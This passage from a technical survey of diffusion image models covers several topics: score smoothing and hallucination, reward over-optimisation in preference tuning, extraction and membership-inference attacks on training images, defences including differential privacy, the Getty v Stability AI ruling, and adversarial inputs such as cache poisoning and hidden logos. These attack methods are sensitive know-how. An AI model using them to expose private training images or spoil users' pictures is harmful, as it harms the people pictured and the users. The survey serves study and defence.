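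Either smoothing or a narrow field of view can produce hallucinations on its own. The local theory uses the exact score for each patch, so smoothing can't cause its extra limbs. The three-cluster experiment generates single numbers, so a narrow field of view can't cause its errors. Nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes to bad hands in a large text-to-image model.

### Does the same smoothing prevent copying?

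Networks produce new images only because they depart from the empirical score. One could argue, pessimistically, that the smoothing that allows this also produces impossible images, so reducing either copying or hallucination must increase the other.

The first of the argument's three premises, that networks learn a smoothed score, has good support. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) trained small networks on the two points −1 and +1 and found that a penalty on large weights replaced the sharp jump in the score between them with a gentle ramp. Samples on the ramp spread out over the gap between the points. If the ramp runs from −0.8 to 0.8 at some noise level, a sample at 0.4 ends at 0.5, while one at 0.9 still ends at +1, copying the training point.

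The second premise, that the filled gaps contain impossible images, holds only for some data. If −1 and +1 stand for the absence and presence of a square, 0.5 is not a valid picture, but if they are shades of grey, 0.5 is another shade.

The third premise, that a single amount of smoothing controls both failures, is the weakest, because it also matters which images the model blends. Kaiser and Kollmann illustrate the geometry with training points on a circle. If the radius is 1, the midpoint between two points 10 degrees apart is 0.996 from the centre, almost on the circle, but the midpoint between points 90 degrees apart is 0.71 from the centre. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect in CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained networks on a score that blends each image with its 100 nearest neighbours.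 With strong smoothing, FID was 50.8 when they chose neighbours by comparing pixels and 8.0 when they used features from an image-recognition network. Without added smoothing, it was 6.5.

The effect of dataset size is also hard to reconcile with a single control that trades copying off against hallucination. Smaller datasets lead to more copying, and in the cluster experiments they led to more hallucinations too. With such a trade-off, one of the two should have become rarer.

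Bhosale and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using pictures of chessboards. A program can check whether each position is legal and whether it appeared in training, so each board can be classed as invalid, copied, or valid and new. Sharpening the score reduced invalid boards from 11.7% to 9.3% in a latent diffusion model and increased the share of valid new ones. This is only weak evidence against a strict trade-off, because with about 10<sup>44</sup> possible positions, a model is unlikely to copy one exactly.

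A better test would use a dataset that has checkable rules and is small enough for copying to be common. Researchers could vary the smoothing separately at each noise level and count all three kinds of output. The noise level matters because *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) finds that memorization is essential only at low noise. If one kind of smoothing controls both failures, copies should become rarer whenever invalid images become more common. If some settings reduce both, the pessimistic argument fails.

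The test also needs an agreed rule for what counts as invalid. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on images of pet cats and caracals, which are wild cats with long ears. The model generated a grey animal with a caracal's face and short ears, and they took this as a sign of generalization. Under the definition used by Aithal and colleagues, the same image might be a hallucination.

### Optimising a learned reward

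Preference tuning introduces another imperfect objective, because even a reward model that nobody has poisoned makes mistakes. The developer tunes the generator to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of images from the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the base model. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. As He, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *GARDO*, the best possible solution is

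$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a garish picture scores 0.2 higher than a natural one that people would prefer, and the base model produces the garish one a thousand times less often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher score multiplies the odds of the garish picture over the natural one by about 7, so it stays rare. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 485 million, and the garish picture becomes almost 500,000 times as common as the natural one. The score rises while the quality it should measure falls, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation.

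He and colleagues demonstrated it by tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts. They then measured quality with HPSv3, a reward model that was trained on human preferences and not used in the tuning, and diversity by how much images for the same prompt differed.

| Model | GenEval (optimised) | HPSv3 (not optimised) | Diversity |
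|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Tuned without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Tuned with an ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Tuned with GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to include the right objects but drew them in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The model trained with the ordinary penalty appears to avoid these faults, but it also reached a much lower GenEval score. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared models at similar rewards and found similar faults with and without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty mainly delays them.

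GenEval's reward is a fixed rule, but rewards learned from preferences cause similar problems. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that learned rewards push diffusion models towards recurring styles, colours and templates, though the damage is usually milder than with rule-based rewards. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A model tuned on HPSv3 added an unrequested person, and the image still received a high score, probably because the reward model tends to score attractive pictures of people highly.

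Reward models also fail to penalise the malformed bodies and objects described above. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested HPS, an earlier model in the same family as HPSv3, on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with visible faults such as distorted objects. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. They also tuned an image generator, Janus-Pro, on several different rewards, and duplicated limbs and merged objects appeared every time. Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, but developers use the same kinds of reward to tune diffusion models.

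### Remedies for over-optimisation

GARDO applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. It compares each image's reward with the scores of two other reward models and penalises the roughly 10% of images whose main reward is suspiciously high by comparison. It also updates the reference model periodically and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt. In the table, it matches the GenEval score of the unpenalised model with much less damage. This result depends on the other reward models not making the same mistakes as the main one.

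Another option is to optimise several rewards together. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, adding a preference reward to GenEval restored richer scenes and more natural compositions. Hong and colleagues found that combining rewards helped only partly, because none of them penalised structural faults. They used about 200 example images to build a reward that does, and it scored the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

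Other proposals change how training uses the reward. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) scores images against both a positive and a negative prompt to filter out biases unrelated to the desired quality. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes the problem to applying the same reward at every denoising step, even though early and late steps do different work, and adjusts the optimisation to the stage of sampling.

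Developers also need a way to detect the problem. *GDRO* (2026) describes a model tuned to produce readable text that reached a perfect score of 1.0 by making the lettering dominate the picture. The paper proposes a corrected score that falls when a second reward model, UnifiedReward, detects a loss of quality. But UnifiedReward also misses flaws. In the test by Hong and colleagues, it scored the clean picture higher in only 86 of the 202 pairs and gave both pictures the same score in 92.

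## What a trained model reveals about its training images

A trained image generator can reveal information about its training images. The most serious leak is extraction, in which an attacker recovers a near-copy of a training image they did not already have. Reconstruction reveals less because the attacker starts with part of the image and uses the model to fill in the rest. In membership inference, the attacker already has the whole image and learns only whether it was in the training set.

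Membership inference, which tests whether a particular image was in a model's training set, can reveal private medical information. If a hospital trains a model on scans of cancer patients, anyone who can confirm that a person's scan was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. Membership inference also has harmless uses. For example, someone who posted a photograph of their dog might use it to find out whether a company had collected the picture.

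### When a generated image counts as a copy

The founding study of extraction from image generators is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which later papers usually cite as Carlini et al. It counts a training image $x$ as extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive $x$ can get an image $\hat{x}$ out of the model such that

$$\ell(x, \hat{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2} \;\le\; \tau$$

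Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a limit, which the researchers set at 0.15 for Stable Diffusion. If every value is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 and the image counts as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. When the researchers typed the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion generated an image at a distance of 0.031 from a portrait of her in its training data.

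The extraction procedure must not receive $x$ as input, because the model could then return $x$ without having memorized it. For example, someone who gives a model a photograph to edit and gets the same photograph back has not extracted it from the model.

The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. The result was recognisable, but even the closest training images were more than 0.3 away, twice the limit, so the portrait counts as new by this definition. Nasr and colleagues point out that new pictures of a recognisable person can still harm that person's privacy, so a low extraction count does not mean that a model cannot produce fake portraits.

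A fixed distance limit can also be too generous. On the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, even a limit of 0.05 flagged mostly blue skies and green landscapes, which all look alike. The researchers therefore divided the distance to the closest training image by half the average distance to the 50 closest ones. Suppose a generated car is 0.07 from its closest match and the 50 closest average 0.2. The ratio is 0.7. A blue sky that is 0.06 from its closest match, with an average of 0.07, gets a ratio of 1.7. The lower ratio makes the car the likelier copy, although its closest match is farther away.

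### Near-copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In the main experiment, the attacker has black-box access to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and knows the captions of some training images. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if a prompt keeps producing the same one, the model has probably memorized it.

The researchers picked the 350,000 most duplicated images among the model's 160 million training images and used their captions as prompts. They generated 500 pictures per caption, 175 million in all. To compare two pictures, they cut each into 16 tiles and measured the difference between the worst-matching pair of tiles, because a shared grey background could otherwise make unrelated pictures look alike. If at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another, they flagged the caption and checked those pictures against the training data.

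They then repeated the attack on Imagen, a larger model that Google had kept private. For both models, they also targeted outliers, the training images that differ most from their 1,000 nearest neighbours.

| Model | Training images targeted | Near-copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 by distance, 109 in total after inspection by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 outliers | 0 |
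| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 outliers | 3 |

Even among heavily duplicated images, the attack on Stable Diffusion recovered only about one in 3,200. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This pattern overstates the role of duplication because the attack targeted duplicated images, but 100 copies are still less than a millionth of the dataset.

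Imagen's three outliers are more worrying because each appeared only once in the training data. The researchers targeted outliers because a small set of unusual images can be more exposed even when most of the training data is protected. Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's higher rates to its greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Comparing 23 in 1,000 with 109 in 350,000 exaggerates the difference, though, because the top 1,000 images are more heavily duplicated than the rest of the top 350,000.

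Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion, and 35% of the extracted images carried a copyright notice that restricts their use. All of the extracted images were already public, but a model trained on private medical images would leak those too.

### Filling in a hidden half

Someone who has a cropped or partly covered photograph can use the model to guess the rest. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had a model fill in each one 5,000 times. To choose among the results, they divided the model's denoising error on each by the error of a second model that was not trained on the original. A low ratio suggests that the first model was trained on that picture or one very similar to it.

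The ten best guesses were much closer to the original image when the model had trained on it than when it had not. Partial knowledge of an image therefore makes an attack considerably stronger, and attackers often have it, for example from a thumbnail or a blurred news photograph.

### Recovering pictures without a prompt

An attacker can sometimes recover memorized training images without their captions. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) partially noises an arbitrary picture, denoises it with an empty prompt, and repeats this on each result, for 10,000 rounds. Most pictures keep changing, but the process can get stuck on some memorized ones. In one run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, then moved to a room with a white couch.

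Both rooms are templates that online shops use to display different artworks, so the training data probably contained many copies of each. Too little noise produced plain colours or simple patterns, a moderate amount produced logos and web placeholders, and more produced product photographs and furnished rooms.

The method also helps to distinguish a stored picture from a learned idea. The researchers started with the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", then continued without any prompt. In four of five runs, the same portrait remained for all 1,000 further rounds. With "Abbey Road album cover", the model produced images that resembled the cover but varied from round to round, and the resemblance disappeared within a few rounds after the prompt was removed.

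The attack requires control of the sampler, which every user of an open-weight model has. The experiments took less than 1,000 hours in total on a single graphics processor. Sharma and Martiniani show only a selection of the images they recovered, so nobody can compare their total with the 109 above. They confirmed the Stable Diffusion matches by searching the web, although an earlier study had already traced the two rooms to duplicated training images. The results add to the evidence that a model can hold images that ordinary sampling rarely reveals.

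### Telling copies from lookalikes

An auditor who screens thousands of images will find some close matches by chance. Captions make this more likely, because a caption describing a lighthouse at sunset will produce an image that resembles the training photograph even if the model has copied nothing. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) found that a test using random pictures as its baseline wrongly reported copying for 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized.

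Their solution is to treat these control images exactly like the suspects. They generate pictures from each control's own caption and score how closely the results resemble it. If $k$ of $N$ controls score at least as high as a suspected image, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspect, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The auditor then certifies a set of images chosen so that, on average, no more than 5% are false alarms.

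Majhi and Bagchi applied this to 61 images from MemBench, a collection of prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion. The audit certified copying for 36 of them, and a version that looks for occasional rather than typical copying certified 46. The test may have been too weak to confirm copying of the rest. Two generated pictures per image were enough to certify the 36, so such an audit need not require much computation.

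They also tested whole models by mixing the training images with an equal number of unseen ones and shuffling the "training" and "unseen" labels 199 times. If a model copies nothing, its images should resemble the real training set no more than they resemble a shuffled one. Checking whether each generated image was closest to a training image or an unseen one flagged 7 of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, because a model's images can be closer to its training data without reproducing it. Counting only near-duplicates flagged none of the 24, and both measures flagged all four generators that did copy.

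### Deciding whether a picture was in the training set

Membership inference works on many training images that nobody can extract. The simplest attack adds noise to a candidate image, measures the denoiser's error, and classifies it as a training image if the error is below a threshold. The attack works best at intermediate noise levels, where the gap between the denoiser's error on training images and on other images is widest. Nasr and colleagues got their best results at levels 50 to 300 out of 1,000, and used level 100 for their main attacks.

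A low denoising error is weak evidence that a model trained on a picture, because some pictures, such as a plain blue sky, are easy to denoise either way. Attackers correct for this with shadow models. They train several models of the same kind as the target, each on a random half of the data, so that any given picture is in the training data of some models but not others. They then fit one bell curve to the errors of the models that trained on the picture and another to the errors of the rest, and check which curve makes the target's error more likely.

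Suppose the error on a picture averages 0.10 in shadow models that trained on it and 0.12 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both groups. An error of 0.105 in the target model is then about 2.7 times as likely if it trained on the picture as if it did not. If every model found the picture easy, the errors would be distributed the same way in both groups, and the target's error would not help determine whether it had trained on the picture.

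With 16 shadow models on CIFAR-10, the attack identified 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. Averaging the error over several noise samples and mirrored versions of each image raised the share of training images it found from 7% to 44%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Researchers attacked snapshots of a model from different points in its training and found that the better snapshots leaked more. As image quality improved, measured by FID, the share of training images they could identify at a 1% false positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. The later snapshots had also seen each picture more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of repetition. Developers who improve a model by training it longer also increase the repetition.

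Membership inference was most successful on unusual training images and least successful on duplicated ones. Duplicates are hard to detect because a model may have trained on an identical copy even if the copy being tested was not in its training set. Removing duplicates therefore protects against extraction but does little for the images most vulnerable to membership inference.

### What a positive result is worth

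Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most of the pictures the attack flags can be non-members if few of the candidates were in the training set. Suppose an investigator tests a million pictures, of which 1,000 were in the training set. The attack correctly flags 710 of these members and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 pictures. Only 710 of the 10,700 flagged pictures, or about 7%, are members.

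The stronger attack, which finds 44% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, would flag 440 members and 999 others, so about 31% of the images it flags would be members. If half the candidates were members, as in many experiments, even the first attack would be right about almost 99% of the images it flags. The attacks are therefore more reliable for a photographer who has good reason to suspect a company of training on their images than for someone who searches the whole web for members.

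### Large pre-trained models are harder to test

The 71% comes from models that were each trained on 25,000 tiny images. Training even one large generator can cost millions of dollars, so few attackers could afford to train shadow models of it. Large generators also train on most of their images only a few times. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reported an attack on smaller models that found every member at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but noted that membership inference gets harder as the training set grows.

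Membership inference attacks have performed poorly in tests on large models. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found that existing attacks became much less effective under realistic conditions and concluded that they could not reliably identify unauthorised use of data. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the standard attacks it tries to improve failed completely on pre-trained Stable Diffusion.

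Some earlier successes came from flawed comparisons. As Qi, Wang and colleagues explain in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026), one test took its members from LAION's data and its non-members from a different collection, so an attack could do well by recognising which collection an image came from. In their own tests, which used matched pictures, the simple error attack scored an AUC of 52% to 54% on early versions of Stable Diffusion. AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 50%.

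A new attack tests whether a model was trained on a candidate image by changing the caption instead of the picture. It rewrites the caption in several ways, generates images from each version and compares them with the candidate. If the model was trained on the candidate, small changes in wording should still lead to similar pictures. This method raised the AUC to about 66%, the highest of the eight attacks compared.

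Fine-tuned models are much more exposed. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works because Stable Diffusion never quite erases an image in training. The signal weight is still about 0.07 at the last noise level, and models learn to use this remnant. The attacker uses the public base model to turn a candidate picture into starting noise that carries a trace of it, then gives this noise to the fine-tuned model. If that model trained on the picture, its output is usually much closer to the original than it would be otherwise. The attack needs no access to the fine-tuned model's weights, but it needs a service that accepts the user's own starting noise.

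| Target | Attack | Members found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 model | Shadow models (Nasr and colleagues) | 71% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned text-to-image model | Starting noise (Lian and colleagues) | 21.8% | 1% |
| Pre-trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Denoising error (tested by Qi and colleagues) | 6.5% | 5% |
| Pre-trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reworded captions (Qi and colleagues) | 15.8% | 5% |

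Random guessing would find 5% of members at a 5% false positive rate, so the error attack on pre-trained Stable Diffusion is barely better than chance. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, even the attack using reworded captions would be right about only about 0.3% of the images it flags as members.

Weak evidence from single pictures can become strong when combined. When Qi and colleagues judged sets of 30 pictures together, the AUC rose above 95%. Averaging 30 independent scores reduces their random variation by a factor of about 5.5, while the difference between pictures used in training and those not used stays the same. An artist could test a portfolio with far more confidence than a single painting. But the test works only if the artist also has similar pictures that the developer certainly did not use. If those pictures are newer or in a different style, the test may detect the difference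 in age or style rather than whether the portfolio was used in training.

Qi and colleagues also report success against DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers treated LAION images as members of the training set, but OpenAI has said it did not use LAION's data. OpenAI's own collection may still include many of the same web pictures.

### Removing duplicates and planting test images

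Deduplication is the simplest defence. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and trained again. The number of training images they could find among about a million generated ones fell by only 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect on web-scale models, where copying and duplication were more closely linked, but deduplication cannot protect an image that appeared only once.

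A developer can also measure leakage before releasing a model by planting canaries, artificial images used only for testing. Nasr and colleagues generated a pool of random-noise images, put some into the training data and compared the model's errors on these with its errors on the rest. This requires training only one model. Some canaries reached the highest possible leakage score after appearing just twice. Random noise is unlike any photograph, so the result is better evidence of worst-case leakage than of leakage from ordinary pictures.

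### Changing how the model generates

Other defences change the sampling and leave the weights alone. Several build on findings about how prompts trigger copies. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced much of the copying in version 1.4 to the padding after the prompt. The denoiser always receives 77 text vectors, and when a prompt is shorter, the software fills the remaining places by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP, the model's text encoder, learned to summarise a whole caption in that marker's vector, so with a short prompt the denoiser receives nearly the same summary dozens of times.

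Kim and No took 458 prompts that reliably trigger copies, blanked out different vectors, and compared the results with the original output. They measured similarity with a copy-detection score, where identical images score 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as a copy. The score was 0.42 when they blanked the vectors for the prompt's words and 0.07 when they blanked the vectors for the repeated markers.

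Kim and No's fix fills the empty places with exclamation marks and blanks the one remaining end marker, which lowers the score to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the match between text and image fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. They argue that the repeated markers also explain why Stable Diffusion 2.1, which fills the space differently, rarely makes exact copies. Others credit the removal of duplicates from its training data. Version 2.1 also had a different text encoder, so comparing the two versions can't show which change reduced the copying.

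*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating images that follow the prompt without copying training images. Early in sampling, the method spreads the denoiser's attention across neighbouring words. Throughout sampling, it also strengthens the prompt's words and weakens the filler. When its images were as similar to the training images as a competing method's, they matched prompts slightly better, scoring 0.273 against 0.265. Spreading the attention more reduced copying further but made the images follow the prompt less closely.

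In *Broken Memories* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measure how far the latent code moves at each step. Prompts that trigger copies of training images have an unusually large effect on the predicted noise, and guidance multiplies that effect, making the steps too large. The method estimates the normal range of movement from a small set of ordinary generations, such as 50, and corrects any step outside that range. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it detected memorization with an AUC above 99.9%, reduced the measured rate of copying to 0.0%, and added about 0.01 seconds per image.

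Whether the measured rate of copying is zero depends on how copies are counted. The older fixes that Majhi and Bagchi examined cut copying roughly in half by MemBench's rule. The results varied more in Majhi and Bagchi's audit, where random changes to the prompt left about a third of the certified images detectable, rescaling the attention left a sixth, and optimising the prompt's vectors left none. An image may still be in the weights even if an audit no longer detects it.

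Researchers have also tested these fixes mostly on prompts already known to trigger copies. Those tests don't show whether the fixes would stop cyclic denoising, an attack that works with an empty prompt and no guidance. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch the fixes off.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits what training can learn from any one image. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single image. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

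$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If both are 0, the image has no effect. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, including the image can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Differential privacy limits membership inference. Ignoring $\delta$, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% can find at most 2.7% of members when the privacy budget is 1. The attack on CIFAR-10 found 71% at that rate, which would require a budget of at least 4.3.

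The usual way to limit what a model reveals about any one training image is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the software computes the change each image would make to the model's weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The scaling limits each image's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Both make it harder for the model to learn.

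When Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, training consistently failed, even with a privacy budget of about 50. Either the gradient scaling or the noise alone was enough to make it fail. With that budget, one image could make an outcome about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely, so the formal guarantee would have been almost worthless even if training had worked. In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, private training worked and weakened the attacks, but it severely reduced image quality. Nasr and colleagues also cite a study that trained small diffusion models privately without a large loss of quality.

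Differential privacy is still the only one of these defences that gives a guarantee. Researchers judge deduplication and changes to sampling by the attacks they have tried, and a new attack could succeed where those failed. The bound above limits what the weights can contain, so it applies to every attack, including future ones and those by someone who has the weights.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one image at a time. If a photograph appears 100 times in the dataset, the privacy budget for all its copies together is 100 times as large, which means weaker protection. The same applies to someone who appears in 100 different photographs. A developer who trains with differential privacy therefore still needs to remove duplicates, and may need to count all of a person's pictures as one example.

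### Does a model store copies? Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court in London considered a legal version of this question in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny that it had copied Getty's pictures to train the model. But the court did not rule on Getty's claims over the training or the model's outputs, because Getty dropped both. Getty dropped the training claim because it could not show that any of the copying took place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped the outputs claim saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*.

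The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies. Getty argued that Stability had brought such a copy into the country by distributing the model there. On 4 November 2025, the court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but held that the model was not an infringing copy. The judge found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and were purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

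For the great majority of training images, the model's size supports the judge's view. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues attacked has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 22 bytes per image. This is only an average, however, and for about a hundred images the weights held enough information to produce a near-copy from a caption. Nasr and colleagues noted that technical and legal experts disagree about whether this means that a model "contains" its training data.

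The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty argued something can be an "infringing copy" without anyone having made an actual copy, and that the judge thought the point could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and other software. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as ongoing on 23 November 2026. Because Getty dropped its other claims, English courts have yet to decide whether a developer infringes copyright by training on protected pictures in the UK, or by offering a model that reproduces one of them on request.

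## Inputs altered to mislead the model

Someone who cannot change a model's training data or weights can often still change its inputs. An adversarial input contains a small or unnoticed change that causes a large change in the result. For example, a few stray characters in a prompt can make the model draw the wrong thing. This section covers changes that produce wrong or spoiled images, not prompts altered to obtain forbidden pictures, which attack the safeguards around the model.

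People alter inputs to protect their own work as well as to cause harm. Artists and photographers alter their pictures so that other people's models cannot imitate or edit them. Much of the evidence about how easily an altered input can mislead a diffusion model comes from research on these protections.

### Prompts, starting noise and caches

Adding a nonsense word of five characters to a prompt can significantly change the picture, according to a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The attack searches for characters that minimise

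$$\cos\big(f(p'),\, f(p)\big)$$

where $f$ is the text encoder, $p$ is the original prompt and $p'$ is the altered one. The attacker needs a copy of the text encoder but not of the denoiser. Another attack needs only the finished pictures. It misspells important words or replaces letters with lookalikes, then checks whether the new prompt's pictures differ as a group from the old one's. Comparing single pictures would show little, because two pictures from the same prompt differ anyway.

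Iterative sampling tends to amplify the effect of a misleading prompt, because the denoiser receives the same wrong vectors at every step and guidance multiplies the error. At a guidance strength of 7.5, an altered word that shifts the prompted noise prediction by 0.02 shifts the guided prediction by 0.15. Most users would notice a nonsense word in their own prompt, so typing errors are probably a more common cause of this failure than attacks. Zhang and colleagues found little research on making models robust to such errors.

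A change in the starting noise can grow or disappear during sampling. Suppose the dataset is two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, and the sampler adds no fresh noise. With the best possible denoiser, starting values of −0.01 and 0.01 end at opposite images, while 0.5 and 1.5 both end at +1. In a real model, new starting noise normally gives another picture of the same subject, which is not a failure. But the membership test by Lian and colleagues showed that a faint trace in the noise can survive the whole sampling process. To spoil someone else's picture this way, an attacker must control the starting noise, as with noise backdoors.

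An attacker can use a cache to alter an image even when the user's prompt and noise are both clean. To save computation, an image service can store partly denoised results and reuse them for similar prompts. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, CachePoison, that used such a cache to insert logos into pictures. Reusing a result skips the early steps, which settle the coarse structure, so the remaining steps may refine a planted logo instead of removing it. Suppose a logo covers 400 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.5. In a result saved at a signal weight of 0.6 and a noise weight of 0.8, the difference averaged over those pixels is still 0.3, while the noise averages out to about 0.04. A result saved earlier in sampling would contain a fainter logo and leave more steps to remove it.

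### Faint logos that an editor makes visible

People often generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. Sun and colleagues found that a nearly invisible logo in the first picture can lead the second model to draw that brand. For example, a user who asks for a handbag without naming a brand might receive one with a Chanel logo.

In the first scenario, the attacker runs a free image service. The service generates what the user asked for, with a large plain background, and shifts the colour values in the shape of a logo by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers tested six logos with 100 pairs of prompts each, using commercial editors from Google and OpenAI. The brand appeared in 2.7% of edited pictures on average without the hidden logo, compared with 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% for GPT Image 1.5 when the logo was present.

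These rates apply to favourable cases, because the researchers chose editing requests related to each logo. A hidden Mercedes-Benz logo appeared in 45% of edits that added a car but only 4% of those that added a bag. Busy backgrounds also hid the logo from the editor. The researchers used a model of human vision, rather than human participants, to judge whether people could see the logos.

In the second scenario, the attacker shares a modified image generator that adds the faint logo. This generator was harder to build because a diffusion model tends to omit such a faint pattern or draw it too clearly. The researchers had to train the model first on plain layouts, then on an obvious logo, then on a gradually fainter one. When the generator added the logo, the editors made it visible about 44% of the time.

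The study is weak evidence about denoising in editors because Sun and colleagues describe common editors as autoregressive, which means they predict an image piece by piece. The researchers suggest that these editors pick up the logo because they regenerate the whole image even for a small edit and treat the faint pattern as part of the request.

Their defence regenerates plain background areas before editing. It removed the logo in 87.4% of cases in the first scenario and 92.3% in the second, without knowing which logo to look for. But it also replaces parts of the picture the user may have wanted to keep.

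### How protective changes work

Protection tools search for a change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that does the most damage to a model's output while staying small:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(\delta) \le \kappa$$

Here $D$ measures the damage and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed. One choice of $D$ targets the image encoder $\mathcal{E}$ by making the picture's latent code resemble that of an unrelated picture $y$:

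$$D_{\text{encoder}} = -\lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(y)\rVert^2$$

Another makes the denoiser's noise predictions as wrong as possible:

$$D_{\text{denoiser}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z_t = a_t\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + b_t\,\varepsilon$$

The software works out which way to change each pixel's value to increase the damage, changes it slightly, trims any total change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

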